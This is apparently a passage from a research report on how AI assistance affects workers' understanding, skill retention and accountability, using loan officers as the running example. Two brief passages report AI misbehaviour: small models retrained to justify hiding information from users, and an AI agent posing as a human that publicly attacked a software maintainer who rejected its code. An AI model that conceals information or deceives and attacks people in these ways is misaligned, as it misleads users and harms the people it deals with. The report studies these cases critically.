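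The weaker results may also reflect a real difference between the tasks. In both of these experiments, people worked on an existing program and had to find their way around it with or without AI. In the zic-zac-zoe experiment, the students who wrote their own code had created most of what the questions were about. A loan officer's work resembles both kinds of task. The officer may have written the memo but didn't write the credit policy or the applicant's bank statements, so drafting with AI might affect their knowledge of the memo more than of the policy.

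### Essays and other kinds of work

In the best-known study outside software, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), 54 people wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had written minutes earlier, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. By the third session, 6 of the ChatGPT users still failed. The group may have improved because its members now expected the question, which is a good reason not to announce such a test in too much detail.

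Quoting an essay is an even weaker test of understanding than recognising one's own code, because a person can explain its argument without remembering any sentence word for word. The researchers also recorded brain activity and found weaker connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT users, but such recordings can't show whether someone could defend the essay either.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* comes closest to taking the AI away in its fourth session, where people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had used no tool wrote with it. Only 18 people took part across both groups. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity, while those who had started without a tool remembered more. With so few people, these results are at most a reason to run a larger study. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also criticise the small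 sample, the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of transparency about the procedure.

Shen and Tamkin describe a study closer to office work, in which Wiles and colleagues had consultants without technical training do data science tasks with AI. The consultants lost their new abilities when they no longer had the AI, and Wiles and colleagues compared the tool to an exoskeleton. The study tested whether people could do the work alone, but not whether they could explain what they had already produced. Researchers have also studied whether doctors who perform colonoscopies become worse at finding growths unaided after months of working with AI.

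Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment on legal questions in which the less skilled participants gained most from AI. Like most productivity studies, it measures what people achieve while they have access to AI. None of this shows how well a lender's officers understand memos they wrote with AI. The lender could find out by copying the design of Oertel and colleagues. Each officer would prepare some memos alone and some with the system, then check both kinds, along with a few that a colleague wrote.

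### The experiments compared

| Study | People | Help removed for the test | What they had to do | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | The agent, though the chatbot stayed for the extension | Answer questions about their own program, then extend it | None | 67% with the agent, 84% with the chatbot; extension about equal |
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, university staff and developers | All tools | Find planted faults | Same session, after an interview | About 22% less time per fault in self-written code |
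| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | AI | Answer a quiz on concepts, code and errors | None | 4.15 of 27 points lower after using AI |
| Qiao and Haque | 18 graduate students | Not specified | Answer questions about a website's program | None | No clear difference |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 students | AI and the web, for a second task | Sketch the system, answer questions, do a similar task | None | No clear difference |
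| Kosmyna and colleagues | 54 essay writers | ChatGPT | Quote their own essay | Minutes | 15 of 18 ChatGPT users failed, 2 of 18 in each other group |

None of these tests meets the standard for an unaided explanation, because most of the questions were multiple choice and nobody had to answer follow-up questions about their reasons. Only Oertel and colleagues made people search for faults without showing them where to look. Their results can't provide a d′ for each person, because every program contained faults.

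Many of the participants were students, and an experienced loan officer might do better. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, knowledge of web design strongly predicted comprehension, whichever tool people used. But in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, where more than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, the group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The experienced programmers were beginners only at Trio, a Python library. An officer with 20 years in consumer lending who moves to farm loans would be in a similar position.

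The tasks were also short, lasting 15 minutes to two hours, and nobody had to answer for the result. Loan officers who expect complaints from applicants may read the AI's text more carefully than students who want course credit. But the students had only one program to think about, while a loan officer may have 30 files waiting.

Every test took place on the same day as the work, but an applicant may call three weeks later, and an auditor may come after a year. By then, people who wrote everything themselves will have forgotten much of it too. The gap between them and people who used AI might therefore shrink with time, or it might grow if people remember what they worked out longer than what they read. Repeating the questions after a month could test this with little extra work.

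It's also hard to say how newer AI systems would change these results. The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, date from 2024 and 2025. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do more of the work to leave people with even less understanding. Oertel and colleagues consider this possible, but add that a better model may write code that is closer to what people expect and therefore easier to follow. Their participants often complained that the AI's code used unfamiliar functions or was needlessly complicated. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so if people learn by correcting mistakes, they would have fewer chances to learn.

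### Ways of using AI that preserved understanding

People in the same experiment used the same AI very differently. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
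| Asked it again and again to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Let it write, then asked questions about the result | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The differences are large, but the 86% comes from two people. The participants also chose their own approach, and those who cared most about understanding Trio may have both asked more questions and learned more. Time spent on the code did not seem to help on its own, since people who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

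Asking an AI system for explanations may not be enough for users to understand its work. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, six of the students who used the agent asked it to explain their program. Their comprehension averaged 64%, slightly below that of students who pasted the task description into the agent, though perhaps they asked because they were already confused. Nine students who told the agent in technical terms what to change averaged 74%.

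Careful reviewing was also associated with better understanding. Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending the next request. But the careful reviewers had also scored higher on the initial web design quiz, 71% against 60%. Their 78% was still below the chatbot users' average of 84%.

Oertel and colleagues measured how much of the final program came from the AI and how much of the task description people had copied into their prompts. They took copying as a sign of low engagement. People who relied heavily on the AI's code or copied a lot needed more time per fault, and those who did both needed even more than the two habits separately would suggest (p = 0.002). Surprisingly, people who rated themselves as more skilled with AI were also slower, by about 35% for each point on a five-point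 scale. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so another experiment needs to confirm it.

Alakmeh and colleagues divided their participants into three types. The eight "AI-steered" developers, who let the AI plan and carry out the work or struggled without it, had an average comprehension score of 0.36. The ten "understanding-gated" developers, who insisted on understanding a change before making it, averaged 0.76. The researchers used the comprehension results to help decide who belonged to which type, so some of this difference was bound to appear.

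Understanding is not always enough to do the work. Only three of the ten understanding-gated developers finished the registration task, and none finished the login task. They knew how the system fitted together but got stuck on details of the programming tools. Similarly, a loan officer might explain a refusal well but be unable to process applications during an outage because they no longer know how to request a credit report by hand.

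The main comparison by Balepur and colleagues is the best evidence that how people use AI affects what they understand, because it randomly assigned students to the agent or the restricted chatbot. Students who had to write the code themselves, with AI help on the details, understood it better. They also completed less of the task, and one called the chatbot totally useless. A lender could try the same arrangement by letting the system answer questions about policy while the loan officer writes the reasons for the decision. It should expect slower work and some complaints, and would have to decide which loans justify them.

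### Whether people knew how much they understood

In the lending study by Chromik and colleagues, people overestimated their understanding until they saw their results. The programming students studied by Balepur and colleagues were more realistic. They rated how well they understood their program before the questions began, and these ratings explained about a third of the variation in comprehension scores. Agent users rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did, and they did understand less. They still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use.

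Shen and Tamkin's participants who worked without AI reported learning more than those who used it. Some who used it wrote afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. In Alakmeh and colleagues' experiment, the AI-steered developers rated their confidence about making a similar change at 1.9 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for the three most capable participants.

Programmers may judge their own understanding more accurately because programming gives them evidence of it. They know that they understand a part of the program if they have just spent 20 minutes fixing an error in it, and they know when they have pasted in a whole solution that they did not write. The participants in the lending study had only looked at coloured tables.

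But a rating that is accurate on average can still be wrong for one person. In Oertel and colleagues' study, 18 of the 33 people who rated their programs gave the same rating to the one they wrote alone and the one they wrote with AI. Seventeen gave their understanding of the AI-assisted program the highest possible rating, although participants on average missed a fifth of the faults in such programs. An officer who admits to not understanding a memo is probably telling the truth, so a lender could use ratings like these to decide whom to test first, but it would still have to test officers who claim to understand the memo perfectly.

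## Capability risk and the loss of skill over time

Every test described so far measures what an officer can do on one day, but capability risk depends on what the officer can do later, when the system goes down or is given a kind of case it handles badly. An officer may find 18 of 20 planted errors in January, spend ten months approving recommendations that are nearly always right, and find far fewer errors in November. A lender that tests each officer only once would still count her as qualified.

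*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) studies what it takes to keep this ability. An organisation's *verification capacity* is its people's ability to detect a specified error without their usual automated checker. Suppose the lender has bought a program that compares each recommendation with the applicant's bank statements and flags any debt the applicant has already repaid. The lender's verification capacity for this error is its officers' ability to catch such debts with the program switched off.

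The test files should resemble the files that officers would face after a real failure. If the program fails because a server is down, the officers will face ordinary files. But if it fails because the lender has started lending to farmers, whose bank statements it misreads, the officers lose the program just as the files become unfamiliar. A good score on last year's consumer loans would then overstate how well they can work without it.

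### Lost skill, deference and losing track of a case

A loan officer who misses a repaid loan may no longer be able to read a bank statement closely. Or the officer may still be able to, but rely on the AI system to flag anything important. Or the system may have handled the application for three weeks, so the officer, who saw only the end, doesn't know what is in the file. Gan and Gan separate these three problems, and a lender needs a different test for each.

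The lender can check for **lost skill** by repeating the seeded-error test without the program, using new files of similar difficulty each time. A falling d′ suggests that officers are losing skill, provided they try equally hard each time. Small losses are hard to detect. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound files measures the square of d′ with a standard error of about 0.8, but in their example one period without practice would lower that square by only 0.37. To detect a loss that small, a lender would have to pool its officers' results or wait longer between tests.

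To detect **deference**, the lender compares officers working alone, the program working alone, and officers working with the program. In Gan and Gan's model, the squares of the d′ values add up. If officers alone have a d′ of 1.65 and the program has 2.5, officers with the program should reach about 2.99. If they reach only 2.5, they add nothing to the program, even though they can find errors without it. They may be deferring to it, or they may be noticing the same errors as the program. The lender can distinguish these by taking files in which the program missed an error and giving them to some officers with the program and to others without it. If only those without it find the error, the others are probably deferring. (The addition works only if the program reports how suspicious a file is. A plain yes or no contains less information.)

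A colleague can test whether an officer has lost track of a case by interrupting halfway through and asking what the system has established and which documents are missing. The officer then gets ten minutes to read the file. An officer who finds the error after reading it still has the skill, but would also need those ten minutes in a real failure.

### Why a better checker can weaken human skill

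Gan and Gan's model starts with three sources of evidence about whether a file contains an error. Some evidence is available to anyone, such as a sum that doesn't add up. An automated checker supplies more while it works, and people with the right training supply the rest. The three add up to the square of d′:

$$d'^2 = \text{evidence available to anyone} + \text{human skill} + \text{checker}$$

In their illustration, the evidence available to anyone is worth 0.25. The checker is worth 2.25, 6.25 or 16, depending on its quality, and nothing when it fails. The false-alarm rate stays at 5%. These numbers are enough to calculate how much people with 2.5 units of skill would add in different situations.

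| Checker | Errors detected without human skill | Errors detected with 2.5 units of skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not working | 12.6% | 50.5% | 38 points |
| Weakest | 47.5% | 72.3% | 25 points |
| Strongest | 99.1% | 99.6% | 0.5 points |

When the strongest checker is working, it leaves so few errors that a user's skill at finding them adds almost nothing, but that skill is very valuable when the checker is down.

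Skill also costs money to keep. In the model, people lose 15% of their skill each period unless they practise or train, and practice means doing by hand what the system would do faster. The organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for by weighing the cost against the harm from missed errors. When it gets a better checker, skill prevents fewer errors on ordinary days, so the organisation pays for less practice and training. It does this even though, in the illustration, it foresees the loss of skill and bears the full harm of every error.

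Gan and Gan simulated three such organisations that differ only in their checker. The table shows how many errors each would detect after the checker has worked for a long time, and after it then fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Checker working | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
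| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The strongest checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. But when it first fails, people detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the weakest checker. Most of this gap closes within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding skill immediately. If a period is a day, a lender could probably tolerate the delay, but if it is a month, hundreds of applicants may receive wrong decisions in the meantime.

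These figures come from a model, not from measurements. Gan and Gan chose the rate of skill loss, the costs and the frequency of failures for illustration, and a lender would have to estimate its own. They also assume that evidence from people and evidence from the checker simply add up. But some tools make an expert more useful, for example by pointing to a document that only an experienced officer can interpret, and improving such a tool could increase the value of skill.

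### Accepting more false alarms during a failure

An organisation can catch more errors during a failure without any new skill if its people become more suspicious. In the illustration, the people who used the strongest checker have a d′ of about 0.85 when it fails. If they may wrongly object to only 5% of sound files, they need strong evidence before they object, and they detect 21.5% of errors. If they may object to 20%, weaker evidence is enough, and they detect 50.6%:

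$$\text{detection} = \Phi(d' - z_{\text{sound}})$$

Here Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a percentage, and *z*-sound is the level of evidence at which people object. *z*-sound is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 0.842 for 20%. Subtracting these from 0.85 gives about −0.79 and 0.01, which Φ converts into the two detection rates.

Among 1,000 files with 50 errors, the officers would catch about 25 errors instead of 11, but they would also hold up 190 sound files instead of 48. They would delay about ten more sound files for each extra error caught. A lender could accept this for a week if a colleague can recheck the files or the applicants can wait, but half the errors would still get through.

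### Why retraining may come too late

Retraining a lender's officers once the checker fails may not be enough, as Gan and Gan show with a simple calculation. Suppose the lender needs a skill level of 1, officers lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The officers must then make four rounds of decisions with the skill they already have.

| Round of decisions | Starting at 1 | Starting at 1.372 |
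|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| Second | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Third | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Fourth | 0.729 | 1.000 |

When the failure begins, the lender needs 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.372 times the minimum skill, or about 37% more. It would need still more with a longer training delay or faster forgetting.

This reserve also raises the pass mark. In the units of the earlier illustration, detecting 90% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5% takes 8.31 units of skill. Officers who start with that much would detect only about 81% by the fourth round. To detect 90% in the fourth round, they would have to start with 11.4 units. That is enough to detect about 96% at the start, so a lender that wants at least 90% throughout a failure should set its initial pass mark there.

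The 10% loss and the four-period delay are assumptions. The lender needs a smaller reserve if newly trained officers are already due to arrive, if checking by hand during the failure keeps officers in practice, or if the failure ends sooner. The lender can estimate the delay from how long past trainees took to become competent, and the rate of loss by retesting officers after months with little practice.

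### What happened to doctors who used AI

The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

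Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

The study was observational and had no comparison centres that never used AI, so it can't show that AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the centres then carried out almost twice as many examinations of the kind studied. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but not for everything that could differ between the groups. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if the earlier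 rates had been unusually high by chance. In the later examinations done with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3%, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before it was introduced. That difference may be due to chance, but it's a reason to suspect that something besides doctors' unaided skill changed.

We also can't tell from the drop which problem the doctors had. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That explanation seems more likely than doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience losing the ability to recognize adenomas in three months.

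Two other studies did not find the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years and found no decline in detection without AI. However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise favourable editorial, notes that the team included developers of the AI system. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that in the same data, doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI than with it. It suggests that the AI may draw attention to small, harmless growths. If so, a higher detection rate doesn't always mean better checking, and a lender should likewise score serious and trivial errors separately.

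Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 Norwegian doctors work first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
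| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear change between the first and last phases in either group. The less experienced doctors might have improved over those years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a drop of about five percentage points.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and had time to get back into practice. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. A lender worried about a sudden outage is closer to the Polish case, because its officers would have been using the system until the day before. The Norwegian study averages over the whole period after the AI was removed, which could hide a few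 weeks of worse performance at the start.

### Pilots and reactor operators

Airlines have worried about lost skill for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation turned off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, though only two ever practised with all the relevant systems off. They did worse at navigating without the flight computer. Only one pilot completed that task without a significant error, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude.

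The researchers also secretly switched off the warnings for faulty instruments and then introduced faults. When a heading indicator went wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only nine diagnosed the problem. Similarly, a loan officer who has long since lost the habit of comparing documents may still sense that an application is odd without finding out why. Pilots who sometimes practised such failures in training did no better, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar ones. A lender should therefore vary the errors it uses for practice.

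Pilots reported thinking about unrelated things 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5% when it was not. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think pilots who stop following the flight may lose their navigation skills. But they tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't show that anyone had become worse at navigating.

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power require recent practice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses* requires US power reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators must also pass an operating test every year. Under the standard programme, they practise rare events every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, on a simulator if necessary.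 According to Gan and Gan, US airline pilots need at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days.

A rule that people should practice a skill doesn't help much if nobody records whether they do. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator could not easily determine how often pilots were doing so.

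Gan and Gan suggest that other organisations copy three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular test and a supervised return to work for people who fall short. They would base the minimum on how many errors people must be able to detect, not on hours. For a lender, this could mean that each officer assesses ten applications a month without the system, and more if the officers' test results still fall.

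### When lost skill does little harm

One could object that a lender shouldn't pay for skills it hardly ever needs. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors over the long run, even with its failures included, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. AI also brings benefits in colonoscopy. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 examinations at US veterans' hospitals, in which detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI became available and fell slightly elsewhere. If nearly every examination uses AI, patients may be better off even if their doctors become somewhat worse at working without it.

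The objection is right when the organisation has another protection that works in time. A lender that can postpone decisions for a week without hurting applicants can wait for the checker to return. It may also have a second checker that catches the same errors, or experienced reviewers it can call in before the next decision. Gan and Gan accept that the human reserve can then be small or zero. The length of failures matters as well as their frequency, since a lender can wait out 50 one-hour outages more easily than one 50-hour outage.

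All of these protections depend on someone noticing the failure. If an update makes the program miss repaid loans, it will go on approving files as usual, and nobody will postpone anything. The lender can guard against this by regularly testing the program itself on new files with known errors. The same update might also introduce mistakes into the recommendations, making errors more common just when the program stops catching them.

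A lender may also judge the risk by its own losses, although a wrongly refused applicant bears much of the harm. When Gan and Gan had the organisation with the middle checker count only 30% of the harm from errors, it kept less skill, so its people detected 23% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 50%.

Some organisations can't accept a very bad week in exchange for a good average, so they may set a minimum share of errors that people must be able to detect during any failure. In the simulation, a 50% minimum raises the cost of using the strongest checker, including training and the harm from errors, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period. The middle checker costs 1.203. With these assumed numbers, the strongest checker is still the less expensive choice after the organisation pays for enough training to meet the minimum.

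## Whether answering for a decision requires understanding it

A lender could pay for enough training to keep operating through any failure of its AI system and still have nobody who can explain why a particular applicant was refused. That is a failure of accountability if answering for a decision requires understanding it.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor must answer to. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, where the forum might be a parliament, a court or an audit office, but it can also be one person, such as a superior or a journalist. He writes "consequences" instead of "sanctions" because an ombudsman often cannot punish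 anyone but can still put things right.

A loan officer might explain a refusal to a complaints panel by saying that debts took 45% of the applicant's income. The panel might then ask about a bank statement showing that the applicant has repaid her car loan, and overturn the refusal. A lender that only publishes its credit policy and logs every decision is transparent but not yet accountable by Bovens's definition, because no particular forum examines the log.

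Several people can be "responsible" for the same refusal in different senses. Suppose a clerk at the car finance company helped cause the refusal by not recording the applicant's last payment. The lender may be liable, meaning the law can make it pay. The applicant may blame the loan officer, meaning she thinks the officer did something wrong. The head of lending may be accountable, because the regulator will ask her to explain what happened, even if she did nothing wrong.

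### An argument for requiring understanding

The argument that accountable people must understand their decisions has three premises:

1. To be accountable for a decision is to owe someone a justification of it.
2. People can justify only what they can state and defend under questioning.
3. A log, or a reason that the system wrote, is not that person's justification.

The paper concludes that someone who can't explain a decision unaided can't properly answer for it. They are still obliged to answer for it, just as a borrower with no money still owes the debt. For example, an officer who can't explain a refusal still owes the applicant an explanation.

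### Liability without understanding

The law often holds people responsible for harm regardless of what they understood. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for the damage a defective product causes even if it took all reasonable care. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for certain wrongs its employees commit at work, whether or not it knew about them. A lender could likewise compensate every wrongly refused applicant without anyone knowing how its system works. Perhaps, then, being accountable doesn't involve owing a justification.

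The usual reply is that these rules determine who pays, and payment is only one possible consequence after someone has given an account. The applicant with the repaid car loan might be glad to get €500, but she still wouldn't know whether to apply again, and the lender wouldn't know how many other people it had refused for the same reason.

This reply depends partly on what "answering for a decision" means. If it only means compensating the victims of errors, liability is enough, and the lender doesn't need officers who can explain its decisions. The premise holds when someone needs the reasons for a decision, such as an applicant who wants to appeal.

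### Relying on experts

Executives answer for many things they couldn't work out themselves. The head of a lender usually can't derive its statistical model of defaults, and a board approves accounts it didn't prepare. If people could justify only what they could defend in every detail, hardly anyone could run a large organisation.

But the chief executive and the loan officer made different decisions. The chief executive decided to use the system. She can defend that by saying who tested it, on which files, how often it was wrong and what would make her withdraw it, which is warranted deference. The officer decided, at least on paper, that this applicant shouldn't get a loan. The system's 95% accuracy is a reason to use it, but an officer who knows only that figure can't answer an applicant who says her file is one of the other 5%.

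What people need to understand therefore depends on what they actually decided. In some workplaces, the officer only enters the data and reads out the result. That officer can honestly say so and tell the applicant who can review the case. Whoever let the system decide must then justify the refusal, even if the officer's name is on the letter. If several people each understand one part, their accounts must also fit together, which makes a team harder to score than one officer.

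A reason can bind the person who gives it, even if she came up with it after deciding, as people often do. If an officer says she refused someone because debts above 40% are too high, a colleague can object when she approves the next applicant at 45%. She then has to change either her decision or her reason. This is why we can expect more of an officer's account than of the system's paragraph, even though people don't know their own reasons very well. Nobody can hold a system to its reasons this way unless someone compares its files, as the formal and casual letters about the vacation loan illustrated.

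### Records and preparation

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of the reasons a system writes. They propose treating an AI system as a "proxy actor" and its written rationale as an account that auditors can examine, even if the system wrote it after choosing what to do. They argue that a forum judges the explanation it receives, not processes it can't observe.

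To test the idea, the researchers trained three small models on examples that reject ordinary norms of fairness. In made-up dilemmas, the original models mostly cited safety and transparency, while the retrained ones justified hiding information as a way to protect the user or avoid trouble. The researchers could link the language of these justifications to the training examples.

A lender's auditors could learn something about a system this way. But Nguyen and colleagues present the proxy actor as a method for audits and don't claim that a system can bear responsibility. An officer can still adopt the system's paragraph as her own reason, and it doesn't matter who wrote it first if she has checked it against the bank statement and can defend it. The premise about logs and system-written reasons is right only if nobody has adopted the reasons in this way.

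The word "unaided" is harder to defend. Regulators often send written questions and allow weeks for a reply, and witnesses bring files. Someone giving an unaided explanation may likewise use anything except the AI system, including the case file. But suppose an officer prepares for a hearing with a chatbot the night before, then answers every question well with the chatbot switched off. She understands the refusal by then, and the panel gets the explanation it needs.

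The panel still doesn't know whether the officer understood the refusal when she signed it. Accountability concerns what she did at the time, and she may have approved it in 40 seconds and worked out the reasons the night before she explained it. A lender that wants to know whether its officers really review decisions has to test them close to the time they sign, or have them write a short reason in the file in their own words.

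### The three-year test

*The three-year test* (Shabad, 2026) suggests a much more demanding check, in which an organisation asks whether a senior leader could defend an important decision from three years ago under hostile questioning, without documents or preparation. Shabad argues that a complete audit trail may not show whether anyone understood what was happening, and that regulators use people's answers to judge whether they can trust the organisation. He is an enterprise architect and former head of information security, and he reports no trial of the proposal.

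His main example, Danske Bank, fits the test poorly. The bank's chief executive resigned in 2018, on the day it published its own investigation of a money-laundering scandal. The Danish regulator found that the bank had documented its decisions so poorly that its boards could not answer some of the regulator's questions. Better documents would have helped them, but people take the three-year test without documents. Three years is also long enough for people to forget decisions they made entirely by hand, so failing the test wouldn't show that automation was the cause.

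A fairer version might give the leader an hour with the file, including notes people made at the time, but no AI system to explain it. Shabad's advice to boards is useful with either version. For each heavily automated task, they should ask who could explain a decision three years later, and on what basis. They should also find out what knowledge is lost when an experienced employee leaves. If the officer who handled most of the farm loans retires in June, the lender may have nobody left who could explain those decisions.

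### When nobody can answer, or the wrong person has to

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*. Machines that learn can behave in ways that neither their makers nor their users could predict or control, so it seems unfair to hold either group responsible. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, name the usual conditions for responsibility as knowledge, control and a causal connection. They also list four kinds of gap, a division that comes from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. At a lender, the four might look like this:

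- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for a wrongful refusal, because nobody could have foreseen it.
- **Moral accountability:** the officer can't explain her own part in the decision to the applicant.
- **Public accountability:** a state-owned lender can't explain its refusals to parliament.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who build and run the system don't see it as their duty to prevent harm, so nobody checks how it treats seasonal workers.

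Better explanations could narrow the gaps in moral and public accountability. If nobody is to blame for an error, a better explanation wouldn't change that, but perhaps it doesn't need to, since a lender can still correct the error and compensate for it.

In some arrangements nobody can answer for a decision, however well each person understands their own part. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, give the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One such agent, which used a made-up human identity, publicly attacked the maintainer of a software project after the maintainer rejected its code, and nobody could identify the person running it. The case showed 17 of the 20 warning signs the researchers had drawn from 15 papers and 27 interviews. They picked it to illustrate their list, so it can't show how common such situations are. A lender could face a milder version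 if its vendor refuses to discuss individual files and nobody records which version of the model was running. The lender would then have to change its contract and its record-keeping, because training its officers wouldn't help.

Sometimes the wrong person answers for a decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, because a human operator can take the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. An officer who has two minutes per file and no power to reverse a refusal is in this position if her name is on every letter. Understanding the decisions wouldn't protect her. A test could make things worse if the lender answered complaints by saying that she had passed and should have caught the error. The lender should therefore record, next to each score, how much time and authority the officer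 has in her real work.

People seem inclined to put responsibility on the human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with about 1,800 participants. Each participant read about a bank employee who processed loans with a partner, either an AI system or another person. Something went wrong, and the story gave no reason to blame the employee more than the partner, or the reverse. Participants then rated the employee's responsibility from 0 to 100. In some versions, they imagined being the employee.

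| What went wrong, and whom participants judged | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, oneself (first experiment) | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Serious lending misconduct, someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| Filing error, someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Irresponsible lending, oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discrimination, someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Discrimination, oneself (fourth experiment) | 55.6 | 45.3 |

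The researchers attribute this result to people seeing an AI system as less free to act than a human colleague. These were imagined cases, and the researchers didn't register their plans in advance. They also didn't vary how much the employee understood, so we don't know whether a good explanation would have reduced the ratings.

How an organisation describes its AI may matter too. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that when researchers presented an AI system to managers as an "employee", the managers found 18% fewer errors and put less responsibility on individuals, by 9 percentage points. But in an account of what appears to be the same experiment, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy says that most differences between the groups were too small to be statistically significant. The result is a weak basis for any general rule, because the only clear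 exception was managers whose companies already had AI "employees".

### Staff who explain decisions they did not make

*‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) compares three groups of employees who have to present an AI system's decisions and can't easily overrule them: loan consultants at a large German bank, seed sorters at a plant-breeding company and recruiters at a consumer goods firm. One researcher studied each workplace for two to six years by watching people work and interviewing them.

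From 2017, the bank let its system decide on loans. When the system refused a loan, consultants received a page of bulleted reasons that often made no sense to them. One consultant described an applicant with an above-average income and no debts whose finances the system labelled unstable. Consultants were afraid of looking unnecessary, so many hid the page from customers and gave reasons from their own experience, such as a new income threshold.

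In one meeting, a consultant told a customer that he had a bad credit history. When the customer said he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about, and the customer gave up. The exchange had the form of an account, with a question and an answer, but the consultant had made up the reason, so it explained nothing about the decision. A justification therefore has to be true as well as defensible under questioning, and the forum has to be able to find out if it is false.

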